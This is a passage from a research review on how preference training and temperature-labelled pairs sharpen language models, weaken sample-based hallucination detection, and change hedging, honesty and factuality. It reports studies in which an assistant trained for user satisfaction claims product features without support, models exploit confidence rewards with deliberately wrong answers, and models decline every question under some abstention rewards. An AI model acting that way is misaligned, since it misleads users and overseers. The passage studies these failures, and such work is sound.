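Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of mode collapse to the preference data. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If so, people who compare answers will favour typical ones, a tendency the researchers call typicality bias. They model the score of an answer y as

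r(y) = usefulness(y) + α log π₀(y)

where π₀ is the model before preference training and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this score into the formula for ideal preference training gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(usefulness(y) / β)

The first factor sharpens the model, and the second favours useful answers. If several answers are equally useful, only the first factor affects their relative probabilities, so the model shifts towards whichever was already most likely. This works badly for jokes, since many jokes on a subject may be equally good.

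Temperature-labelled pairs give the same formula for single choices, with 1/T_low − 1/T_high in place of α and no term for usefulness. Ordinary preference data can therefore both sharpen a model and teach it which answers are better, while temperature labels only sharpen it. This shared sharpening is the main reason to expect temperature-labelled training to have the same side effects as ordinary training.

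Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer's correctness and helpfulness separately. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings, the answer to which a base model assigned higher probability also tended to receive a higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another.

These estimates are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. They are based on average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total. Some of the apparent bias may also be good judgment, since one of two equally correct answers may be clearer, and therefore both more probable and more helpful.

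Zhang, Yu and colleagues also measured variety at each stage of training for Tulu-3, a 70-billion-parameter model, by asking it to continue poems. On a scale where 100 is the most varied, the base model scored 45.4, the model after supervised fine-tuning 20.8 and the model after DPO 10.8. Supervised fine-tuning therefore removed more variety than DPO did, and because it uses no preference data, typicality bias in such data cannot explain that loss.

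### Whether a higher temperature brings variety back

If training only rescaled a model's logits, raising the temperature would restore its original distribution. Undoing sharpening to the third power requires T = 3, and undoing the effect of training on pairs sampled at temperatures of 0.5 and 1 with β = 0.1 would require T = 11. Temperature settings usually go no higher than 2, so a user may be unable to undo even pure sharpening.

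After ordinary post-training, a higher temperature seems to help much less. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor in Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. The branching factor is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, and they computed it by raising e to the average entropy per token of an answer. A model that always chooses evenly between two tokens has a branching factor of 2.

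Post-trained models had branching factors two to five times lower than their base models. The difference was largest at the beginning of an answer, where the branching factor could be 12 in the base model and 1.2 after post-training. In both kinds of model, it usually fell as the answer went on. Yang and colleagues conclude that decoding settings have little effect on post-trained models because they have so few branches to choose from.

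They also produced the same narrowing without training. When they gave a base model the opening words of a typical assistant's reply, such as "Sure", its branching factor dropped quickly. They suggest that post-training mainly steers a model toward predictable continuations it had already learned. If they are right, changing the temperature addresses the wrong problem, because it alters every step of the answer, while the decisive change is in the first few words.

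Raising the temperature can also add noise before it adds variety, as in the earlier example with 50,000 unlikely tokens. Even without such a long tail of unlikely tokens, a strongly favoured answer loses probability slowly as the temperature rises. If the other six days of the week share the remaining 20 per cent of Qwen3's answers equally, Wednesday would still make up 45 per cent at T = 2.

Raising the temperature can add little variety to survey answers. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, told Phi-3, a small model, to answer 193 questions from the World Values Survey as a member of a given group, such as Germans or conservatives. They drew 500 answers to each question and compared them with those of real respondents. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 increased the average variance only from 0.068 to 0.078, and the model's answers still varied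 less than people's. At T = 0.9, it gave the same answer all 500 times to between 6 and 17 questions, depending on the group.

A version of Phi-3 fine-tuned on Reddit posts by members of each group had a variance of 0.104 at T = 0.6, well above the prompted model's variance at T = 1.0. However, its answers often varied more than those of real respondents, and it produced more invalid answers. The study did not test temperatures above 1. The instruction to play a role also narrowed the model's answers by itself, so preference training is not the only possible cause of the narrowing.

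Using more models doesn't solve the problem either, because they resemble each other. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) had 15,000 people in five countries choose between answers to everyday requests, some written to reflect traditional or secular values, or to stress security or self-expression. They then had 21 language models write their own answers. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41 per cent of the participants. People chose from prepared answers while the models wrote freely, which may exaggerate the difference.

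The researchers compared temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 and found that higher temperatures did not consistently cover more values. Asking for variety worked much better. When they prompted a model to write four answers that represent diverse values, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent. Preference data made this way from a single model also taught other models these values better than temperature samples from all 21 models did.

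Verbalized sampling is based on the same idea. The user asks for several answers with their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee. After DPO, Tulu-3 scored about 30 for variety with this prompt, compared with 10.8 when asked for one continuation at a time. Raising the temperature improved the results further.

Models may not need to be asked for probabilities to give varied answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized sampling prompt with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 92.8 per cent of the possibilities for GPT-4o and 92.4 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while verbalized sampling covered 77.6 and 89.3 per cent. With either prompt, these models can still produce answers that repeated sampling rarely finds, so they still know much of the variety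 that is missing from their default behaviour.

### When every sample repeats the same error

Losing variety harms truthfulness most directly by making mistakes harder to catch. Some hallucination detectors sample several answers to the same question from a model and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Semantic entropy, the best-known measure of that disagreement, is zero when all the samples make the same claim.

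Suppose a calibrated model answers 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones. On each easy question, it gives its first choice a probability of 0.95 and one alternative 0.05. On each hard question, it gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its first choice is wrong on 25 of the easy questions and 250 of the hard ones. Before training, ten samples all agree on 60 per cent of the easy questions but on only 0.1 per cent of the hard ones, so disagreement is a useful sign of a hard question. After ideal training on pairs at T = 0.5 and T = 1 with β = 0.1, they all agree on practically all the easy questions and on 96 per cent of the hard ones. Disagreement would then fail to flag about 241 of the 250 hard questions on which the first choice is wrong.

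Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, found the same kind of failure in deployed models. They tested detectors on seven sets of questions and documents with four models, usually drawing ten answers at T = 1. When a model hallucinated, all its samples were grouped as having the same meaning in 39 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, which made semantic entropy zero.

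The next table gives their results for GPT-5.4. Each number is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen hallucination as more uncertain than a randomly chosen sound answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The graded method measures how similar the samples are without sorting them into groups. The token method uses the probabilities of the words in each sample and how much the model's confidence varies between samples.

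| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Graded similarity | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Financial summaries | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Questions needing several facts | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Long regulatory documents | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

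Semantic entropy did no better than guessing on four of the seven datasets. But on financial summaries and cheques, the graded method found useful differences among the same samples, so some of the apparent agreement came from how Pawar and colleagues grouped the answers. They grouped texts whose numerical representations were similar enough, which may put two summaries that differ in a single figure in the same group. The datasets had only 30 to 200 examples each, and the study did not compare models before and after preference training, so it cannot show that training caused the agreement.

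Token probabilities can reveal doubt that doesn't show up in the samples. A model that gives a false name a probability of 0.9 will often repeat it ten times in a row, but the remaining 0.1 is still visible in the probabilities. However, among hallucinations on which all the samples agreed, 21 to 56 per cent, depending on the dataset, scored as more certain on the token method than a typical sound answer, so neither method can easily detect them.

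Sharpening would also weaken the token signal. In the example above, it raises the model's confidence in its first choice from 0.50 to 0.996 on the hard questions and from 0.95 to almost 1 on the easy ones. Confidence is still higher on the easy questions, so a detector that reads exact probabilities could separate the two groups with a new threshold. A user who sees only the answers, or probabilities rounded to the nearest per cent, would find the model almost equally certain on both groups.

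## Expressed uncertainty and honesty

If a model writes "I think" or "I'm not sure", users may learn that it is uncertain between two answers even when they cannot see this directly. Training on temperature-labelled pairs can make such phrases more or less common, because it strengthens whichever kind of reply the model already gives most often.

### What sharpening does to a hedge

In the simplest case, the model makes a single choice between a hedged reply and a plain one. The table shows how often it hedges before and after sharpening. For pairs sampled at temperatures of 0.5 and 1, the ideal result is the third power when β = 0.5 and the eleventh power when β = 0.1.

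| Before training | Third power | Eleventh power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| 40% | 23% | 1% |
| 60% | 77% | 99% |
| 90% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

If the four rows are four questions of increasing difficulty, the untrained model hedges more often as the questions get harder. After sharpening to the eleventh power, it almost never hedges on the first two and almost always hedges on the last two.

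*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers a way to describe this change. It models the chance that a language model declines a question as a logistic function of the model's confidence and the question's difficulty. Its parameters include a threshold and a "policy temperature", which sets how gradually the model moves from answering to declining. Sharpening to the power k would divide the policy temperature by k and leave the threshold unchanged.

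A sharp threshold can be useful because a model that always hedges below a certain confidence is easier to interpret than one that hedges at random. But sharpening cannot correct a threshold so low that the model hardly ever hedges. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites a test in which ChatGPT answered 67 per cent of questions about news articles incorrectly but hedged in only 7.5 per cent of its responses. If it hedged at that rate on every question, sharpening to the third power would reduce the rate to 0.05 per cent.

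Real hedges come in many wordings, so the single-choice figures are only a guide. Suppose a model begins 60 per cent of its replies with a hedge, split equally among six openings such as "Perhaps" and "Probably", and begins the rest with "The". Sampling at T = 1/3 lowers the share of hedged replies to 9 per cent, because each hedge is less likely than "The". If all six hedges begin with "I", as in "I think" and "I believe", the share rises to 77 per cent, because "I" is more likely than "The" as the first word.

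### Measurements at different temperatures

No published work seems to measure how often hedging words appear at different temperatures. The closest evidence concerns models that decline to answer. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave models logic problems with the options "True", "False" and "Unknown", although the correct answer was always true or false. When they raised the temperature from 0 to 2, the models chose "Unknown" more often, by at most 7.4 percentage points. On these problems, preference labels that favour low-temperature answers would therefore slightly penalise "Unknown".

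Models did not always choose "Unknown" because they were in doubt. Adding "Unknown" as an answer option lowered accuracy by about 20 points on average, and models chose a meaningless option such as "Cerulean" nearly as often. When Ling and colleagues removed the option, the models correctly answered about 66 per cent of the problems they had declined. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, so many of the abstentions probably reflected doubt.

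Refusals of harmful requests become less common at high temperatures. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that seven models sampled at T = 2 still refused, on average, 91.9 per cent of the requests they had refused under greedy decoding. The comparison included only requests the models had already refused, so the rate could not rise. These refusals also do not express doubt about facts.

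Majority voting also offers a clue about sharpening, since both favour a model's most common answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) took majority votes among increasing numbers of answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to factual questions. As the number of answers per vote grew, wrong answers became rarer, while correct answers and "I don't know" became more common. Sharpening might therefore make this model more cautious. But lowering the temperature could have a weaker effect, because a vote can count every version of "I don't know" as one answer, while temperature acts on each wording separately.

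### Whether the wording matches the model's own doubt

More frequent hedges help only if they appear where the model is unsure. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do on three sets of short factual questions. The researchers had another language model rate how doubtful each answer sounded, and compared the ratings with the semantic entropy of the answering model's samples. The correlation averaged about 0.3 for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 0.60 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For the smaller Llama model, it was only 0.05 on one set of questions.

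Ji and colleagues also found that a single feature inside each model controls how doubtful its answers sound. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for questions that the model answered with the most doubt, then subtracted the average for questions it answered with the least, which gave a direction in the space of activations. Moving the activations along this direction made answers sound more doubtful, and moving them the opposite way made them sound more assured. A direction from one set of questions also worked on the other two.

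They then used this direction to make the model's wording express doubt where it was missing. When a detector flagged a likely hallucination, they moved the activations by an amount that depended on how far semantic entropy exceeded the doubt expressed. The table gives the average results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48.5% | 46.4% |
| Declined to answer | 19.1% | 27.9% |
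| Wrong but hedged | 0% | 3.4% |
| Wrong and confident | 32.4% | 22.3% |

About two thirds of the drop in confident errors came from the model declining more questions and so giving fewer wrong answers. The rest came from hedging answers that were still wrong. Disturbing the model in any direction also had some effect. On Natural Questions, a random direction reduced confident errors from 40.2 to 35.2 per cent, while the direction associated with doubt reduced them to 26.2 per cent.

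These results suggest that training could change a model's wording without changing how much its samples disagree, or the reverse. Sharpening would also weaken the repair by lowering the semantic entropy it relies on. *Monte Carlo Temperature* similarly reports that sampling temperature strongly affects the quality of uncertainty estimates based on repeated samples.

A model might use hedges consistently, even if it uses them differently from people. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence as the share of its other samples that did not contradict that sentence, then averaged this confidence over all sentences containing the same hedge.

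Average confidence was similar across different hedges. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of these averages was typically between 8 and 29 per cent of their mean, depending on the model, although confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1. For most models, the phrases ranked similarly across datasets, partly because the ranking included sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the average rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A reader may therefore learn more from whether such a model hedges at all than from whether it uses "probably" or "possibly".

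*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a fine-tuning method that teaches a model to add hedges that match its confidence while preserving its underlying distribution of answers. The method needs only the model itself, so a developer can make expressed uncertainty more honest without knowing which answers are true. Temperature labels cannot be used this way because they do not record how confident the model was in either answer in a preference pair.

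### The preference for assured wording

Human judgments and reward models, unlike temperature labels, tend to favour plain statements over hedged ones. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added emphasis 0.82 and hedged statements −1.86. Human judges also disliked hedges, but they did not prefer emphatic statements. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models favoured a response with high stated confidence over the same response with low stated confidence, whether the response was good or bad.

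Newer reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them by adding an admission of uncertainty to some answers. All five scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that people notice fewer factual errors in assertive text, so human judges may reinforce the bias.

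Labels from a biased judge can have the opposite effect to temperature labels. Suppose a model hedges 60 per cent of the time and a judge prefers the plain version of an answer to the hedged one in 70 per cent of comparisons. At β = 1, ideal training on the judge's labels lowers the share of hedged replies to 39 per cent. Temperature labels from samples at 0.5 and 1 would raise it to 69 per cent.

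Labelling low-temperature samples as preferred can amplify a bias that the starting model learned from earlier preference training. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that models trained on human feedback used more emphatic phrases than hedges, while base and instruction-tuned models did the opposite. If the pairs are sampled from a model that already tends to use assured wording, training on them will usually make its wording more assured.

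### Two meanings of belief

Whether this makes a model dishonest depends on what counts as its belief. The model in the earlier example names Sydney as Australia's capital without hedging, although it gives Sydney a probability of only 0.5 and Canberra 0.3. Sharpening to the eleventh power raises Sydney's probability to 0.996.

If a model's belief is its output probability, the trained model is almost certain that Australia's capital is Sydney, so saying so without hedging is honest but badly calibrated. If its belief is an internal representation that training left unchanged, the model still believes Sydney is only about 50 per cent likely, and the unhedged answer overstates its confidence. The same answer would also have overstated its confidence before training, but repeated samples and token probabilities would have revealed the doubt, which they no longer do after sharpening.

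Under the definition from Friedl and colleagues, an answer is honest if it names the value the model considers most likely. If the model's internal belief stays fixed and favours Sydney, sharpening raises the share of honest answers from 50 to 99.6 per cent, even though Sydney is the wrong answer. If the belief favours Canberra, as may happen when a model encodes the right answer but outputs a wrong one, the share falls from 30 to 0.4 per cent. Sharpening therefore makes a model more honest only if its most likely output already matches its belief.

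Doubling the output layer's weights sharpens a model's output distribution without changing any earlier activation for a given text. If the model's beliefs depend only on those earlier activations, this form of sharpening cannot change them.

Ordinary post-training also seems to preserve part of a model's internal representation of truth. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Llama and Mistral models. Using simple claims, such as which country a city is in, they found a direction that separates true statements from false ones. This direction was very similar before and after post-training, and the base model's direction could also be used to change the post-trained model's judgments. The direction for refusing harmful requests changed much more. The stability of the truth direction makes the second view of belief more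 plausible, though it does not prove that the model's belief about each statement is unchanged.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observed a larger gap between belief and assertion. They gave a shopping assistant product information, then checked what it claimed about a feature the customer wanted. The table shows its claims before and after training for immediate user satisfaction, in cases where the product information did not cover that feature.

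| Claim about the feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Unknown | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| The product lacks it | 16.8% | 5.8% |

Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from its probabilities on multiple-choice questions. After training, the model's claims depended less on these beliefs, though the beliefs seemed to lose little accuracy. They conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it.

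The same figures show why the starting model matters for temperature labels. Suppose every case had the average probabilities in the table, and we sharpened them by cubing each one and rescaling them to sum to one. In the original model, the probability of "Unknown" would rise from 62 to 95 per cent. In the model trained for satisfaction, the probability of claiming without support that the product has the feature would rise from 84.5 to 99.8 per cent.

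### What probes and honesty tests could show

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's activations, such as whether an answer is correct. A developer could train a probe on the starting model, then apply it to the model's activations on the same texts after temperature-labelled training. If the probe's estimates stayed the same while the output probabilities became more extreme, that would suggest the model had become more assertive without changing its internal assessment. If both changed together, training would have affected more than the output. However, a probe can show only that the activations contain information about truth, not that the model uses it as a belief. Training might also rearrange the activations so that the old probe no longer works.

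The MASK test compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its statements under pressure, so it does not need the model's activations. When the neutral answers disagree, Ren and colleagues classify the model as having no belief and do not count its statement as a lie. Sharpening would make the neutral answers agree more often. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Three answers sampled at T = 1 would all agree 16 per cent of the time before training, and 48 per cent of the time if training cubed and renormalised those probabilities. More cases would then count as beliefs, and more statements could count as lies, even if the model had learned nothing. Comparing only cases with a stable belief both before and after training would reduce this problem.

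MASK alone also cannot detect overstated confidence. If the model answers "Sydney" to the neutral questions and repeats it under pressure, MASK scores the answer as honest, whether the model's internal confidence is 51 or 99 per cent. Testing for overstatement requires a separate estimate of confidence and a measure of how certain the wording sounds.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can train models to express doubt directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a numerical confidence q between 0 and 1, then rewarded it by

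c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with a 50 per cent chance of being correct, stating a confidence of 0.5 earns 0.25 on average, while stating 1 earns nothing. More generally, if the chance is p, the best stated confidence is p and the average reward is p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and reporting its chance accurately.

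*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula in a different way. It assumes users accept an answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold, and averages the reward over all possible thresholds.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require information from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs to create real uncertainty. They then tested it on similar questions and six other datasets.

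| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training with the confidence reward almost eliminated calibration error on questions similar to the training data, with little loss of accuracy. On the other datasets, calibration error was 0.21, half that of the untrained model, so the improvement only partly carried over.

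Some confidence rewards can favour deliberately wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 and stated confidence is scored with a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50 per cent chance of being correct would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, even if the model stated 50 per cent confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models do exploit some confidence rewards on practical datasets.

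A good confidence reward can also lower entropy. If the earlier model, which writes "90 per cent" more often than "60 per cent", is correct 60 per cent of the time, sharpening still makes it write "90 per cent" more often. The loss in *ConfTuner* (2025) also concentrates probability on one confidence statement, but on the one closest to the true rate, here "60 per cent". Both methods can make the wording completely predictable, but only the *ConfTuner* loss uses information about which answers are correct.

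### Rewarding "I don't know"

Other rewards score declining to answer above a wrong answer. *TruthRL* gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has a chance p of being correct, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so it should answer only when p is above 0.5. Wei and colleagues compared this with a binary reward that scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. The table averages their results on four sets of factual questions, without access to outside documents.

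| Model and training | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 32.1% | 14.8% | 53.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two-way reward | 36.7% | 0% | 63.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three-way reward | 31.0% | 48.5% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 22.7% | 15.9% | 61.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, two-way reward | 28.6% | 0.8% | 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, three-way reward | 18.6% | 68.5% | 12.9% |

The two-way reward made both models more accurate overall but almost stopped them from declining to answer, so they also gave more wrong answers. With the three-way reward, Llama gave nearly as many correct answers as before training and less than half as many wrong ones. Of the questions it answered, it got 60 per cent right, up from 38 per cent. Qwen gave about a fifth fewer correct answers than before training, a larger drop than Llama's.

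*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) checks answers against retrieved documents during training. After this training, Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55.2 per cent of the questions in one factual test, mostly those it would otherwise have got wrong. Its accuracy fell by less than 15 per cent in relative terms.

These rewards can also make a model decline too often. The training method in *TruthRL* samples several answers to each question and favours those with above-average rewards. *KARL* (2026) points out that if a group contains only wrong answers and "I don't know", declining always earns an above-average reward. Early in training, when correct answers are rare, this can lead a model to decline every question. Its samples then all earn the same reward, so learning stops.

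The right reward for declining also varies between models. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a reward of 0.3 made the small model Granite-3.3-2B decline every question in a medical multiple-choice test. With the same reward, Qwen-3-4B declined 41 per cent of questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5 to 10.3 per cent.

On open-ended questions, the same training failed to reduce hallucinations, mainly because the untrained model said "I don't know" too rarely for the algorithm to reward it. Temperature-labelled training could create this problem. A model that says "I don't know" in 40 per cent of its samples for a question would say it in 1 per cent after sharpening to the eleventh power. The chance of at least one such answer in a group of eight samples would fall from 98 to 9 per cent, so later training would have few of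 them to reward.

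## Fact-labelled pairs and the tests that separate the two hypotheses

Rewards for accurate confidence work because they use known answers, and preference labels can also carry information about truth. Researchers have labelled pairs by the source of each answer, by how well its claims agree with the model's other answers, and by checking its claims. Labelling by source has made models much less factual. The other two methods have mostly made models more factual, partly because the models left out doubtful claims.

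### Chosen answers from a better-informed source

A source label, like a temperature label, is assigned without checking the individual answers. In *FLAME* (2024), Lin, Gao and colleagues tested a source label with Llama-2 7B. The model wrote biographies of about 500 people, both with and without passages retrieved from Wikipedia. The researchers then trained it with DPO to prefer the retrieval-backed biographies, and had it write biographies of 183 other people without retrieval. They scored these with FactScore, which automatically splits a text into single claims and reports the percentage that Wikipedia supports.

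| Model | FactScore | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Untrained, with retrieved passages | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Trained to imitate retrieval-backed biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, retrieval-backed preferred to unaided | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |
| DPO, unaided biographies labelled by FactScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |

The chosen biographies were much more accurate on average than the rejected ones, yet after DPO the model's own biographies each contained about 13 more wrong claims and nearly two fewer correct ones. Lin and colleagues suggest that the retrieval-backed text contained facts the model did not know, so training encouraged it to write about things it was unsure of.

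The log-ratio reward shows how this could happen. Given the scores of 55.4 and 39.1, a network that judged claims only on truth would score true claims 0.66 higher than false ones. Suppose that 80 per cent of the retrieval-backed biographies give an exact date of birth, compared with 20 per cent of the unaided ones. A network that judged biographies only on this feature would score those with a date 2.8 higher than those without. It could also give an exact date for a new person, but without a retrieved passage it would often have to invent one.

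Later experiments found similar damage. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B a reference document when the model wrote the chosen answers but not when it wrote the rejected ones. After training, the share of correct sentences in its answers fell from 49 to 39 per cent, and the number of sentences more than doubled.

*Self-Memory Alignment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried several sources of preference data with Baichuan1 and the short factual questions in FactualBench. The table shows the model's accuracy after DPO.

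| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (untrained model) | | 48.2% |
| Its own correct answers | Its own wrong answers | 58.3% |
| GPT-4's correct answers | GPT-4's wrong answers | 49.1% |
| Its own, written with an encyclopedia entry | Its own, written without one | 18.2% |
| GPT-4's correct answers | Its own answers | 5.4% |

The chosen answers were generally correct in all four experiments, so unfamiliar facts cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-4's correct answers did no harm when the rejected answers also came from GPT-4, but they ruined the model when the rejected answers were the model's own. Zhang and colleagues conclude that both answers should come from the same distribution. Otherwise the model can learn to tell the sources apart, for example by style, instead of learning which answers are true.

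Temperature-labelled pairs also come from two different distributions, so they have the same weakness. They are safer in one respect, because the chosen answers contain no outside facts that the model could learn to repeat without knowing them. We therefore can't infer from the FLAME result that temperature labels will cause a similar collapse. But it does show that a model doesn't always become more truthful when its chosen answers are truer on average.

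### Labels from agreement among samples

A claim that a model repeats across many answers is more likely to be true than one it makes only once. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to label pairs without outside facts. In its method, ACPO, a model writes 30 answers to each question, and a small embedding model groups sentences with similar meanings. Each sentence adds one point to its answer's score if its group includes another sentence, and subtracts one if it stands alone. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.

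Agreement still measures the model's confidence, but in claims instead of exact wordings, so a claim doesn't score lower because it can be phrased in many ways. This helps only if the claim is true.

Chen and colleagues compared the trained and untrained versions of Phi-3-mini (about 4 billion parameters) at six temperatures. The table gives some of the results for biographies.

| Model | FactScore | Claims per biography |
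|---|---|---|
| Untrained, T = 0 | 42.9 | 85.3 |
| Untrained, T = 0.3 | 43.2 | 85.2 |
| Untrained, T = 0.9 | 38.4 | 93.0 |
| Untrained, T = 1.5 | 33.3 | 111.0 |
| After ACPO, T = 0 | 51.8 | 67.1 |

No temperature brought the untrained model close to the trained one, so training did more than change the effective temperature. Most of the gain came from making fewer claims. Multiplying the scores by the number of claims gives roughly 37 correct and 49 wrong claims per biography at T = 0 before training, and 35 correct and 32 wrong afterwards.

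Brevity alone does not explain this gain. When trained with the shortest answer labelled as chosen, the model made only 10.6 claims per biography, but its score was 42.8, no better than before. The agreement labels seem to have taught the model to omit claims it would not have repeated. The larger Llama-3-8B gained less, from 55.9 to 58.0, and its biographies became longer.

Agreement between answers fails to expose a false claim when the model keeps making the same mistake. ACPO's threshold is low, so a false claim that appears in one answer in ten would have a 95 per cent chance of appearing in at least one of the other 29. A widespread misconception would pass almost every time.

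Repeating the procedure also reduced factual precision. After a second round, the average agreement score among Phi-3's answers rose from 1.3 to 2.3, but FactScore dropped from 51.8 to 48.2. Chen and colleagues suspect overfitting, since the first round had already run for 25 epochs. The number of claims also rose from 67 to 81, so the model may have become less selective. The agreement score roughly indicates semantic variety, but the comparison includes no measure of entropy or calibration error.

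### Confidence and checked facts on the same answers

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of label more directly. They sampled several answers to each prompt from Llama-1-7B, all at T = 1, and labelled them in two ways. One method used FactScore. In the other, GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, Llama-1-7B answered it 20 times, and the claim's score was the fraction of those answers that matched the most common one. The table gives the average number of claims per answer after training Llama-1-7B.

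| Label | Biographies: correct | Wrong | Share correct | Medical: correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 13.5 | 6.5 | 70% | 10.0 | 6.9 | 60% |
| Model's confidence | 9.7 | 2.4 | 82% | 11.5 | 5.6 | 67% |
| Checked facts | 14.5 | 3.7 | 81% | 12.6 | 4.2 | 75% |

For biographies, training on confidence and training on checked facts produced almost the same share of correct claims. But training on confidence cut the number of correct claims by more than a quarter, while training on checked facts increased it. On medical questions, training on checked facts did better on every measure.

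The confidence label in this experiment rewards answers about subjects on which the model replies consistently. It can therefore help a model choose what to write about, but it cannot show that a consistent reply is false.

Fact-checked labels do not always produce better results. ACPO did better than FactAlign, a method that checks claims against Wikipedia, in three of four comparisons. The two methods also used different training losses, so the labels alone may not explain the result.

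### Checking individual sentences

Gu and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each question at T = 0.8 and used an automatic checker to label each sentence as correct or incorrect. They paired the answer with the highest share of correct sentences, as the chosen answer, with the one with the lowest share, as the rejected answer. Ordinary DPO would still reward any false sentences in the chosen answer and penalize any true ones in the rejected answer. Their method, Mask-DPO, leaves those sentences out of the loss.

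Under greedy decoding, the share of correct sentences rose from 49.2 to 77.5 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 68.4 per cent for ordinary DPO. Neither gain can come from a change of temperature, which does not affect greedy decoding. The two answers in each pair were also sampled at the same temperature.

The size of the improvement is less certain because the checker that labelled the training sentences also scored the results. FactScore, which was not used to label Mask-DPO's pairs, rose only from 19.4 to 25.6 on the same questions.

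Gu and colleagues also varied the temperature at which they sampled both answers. The trained model scored 65.3 per cent with pairs from T = 0.25, 68.0 with T = 0.5, 76.0 with T = 0.75 and 74.2 with T = 1. When the labels came from checked sentences, the two lowest temperatures produced worse training data, probably because they gave the checker less variety to choose from.

They also tested whether training only shifts probability among answers the model could already produce. They sampled up to 256 answers to each question and kept the most factual.

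| Model | 1 answer | Best of 16 | Best of 256 |
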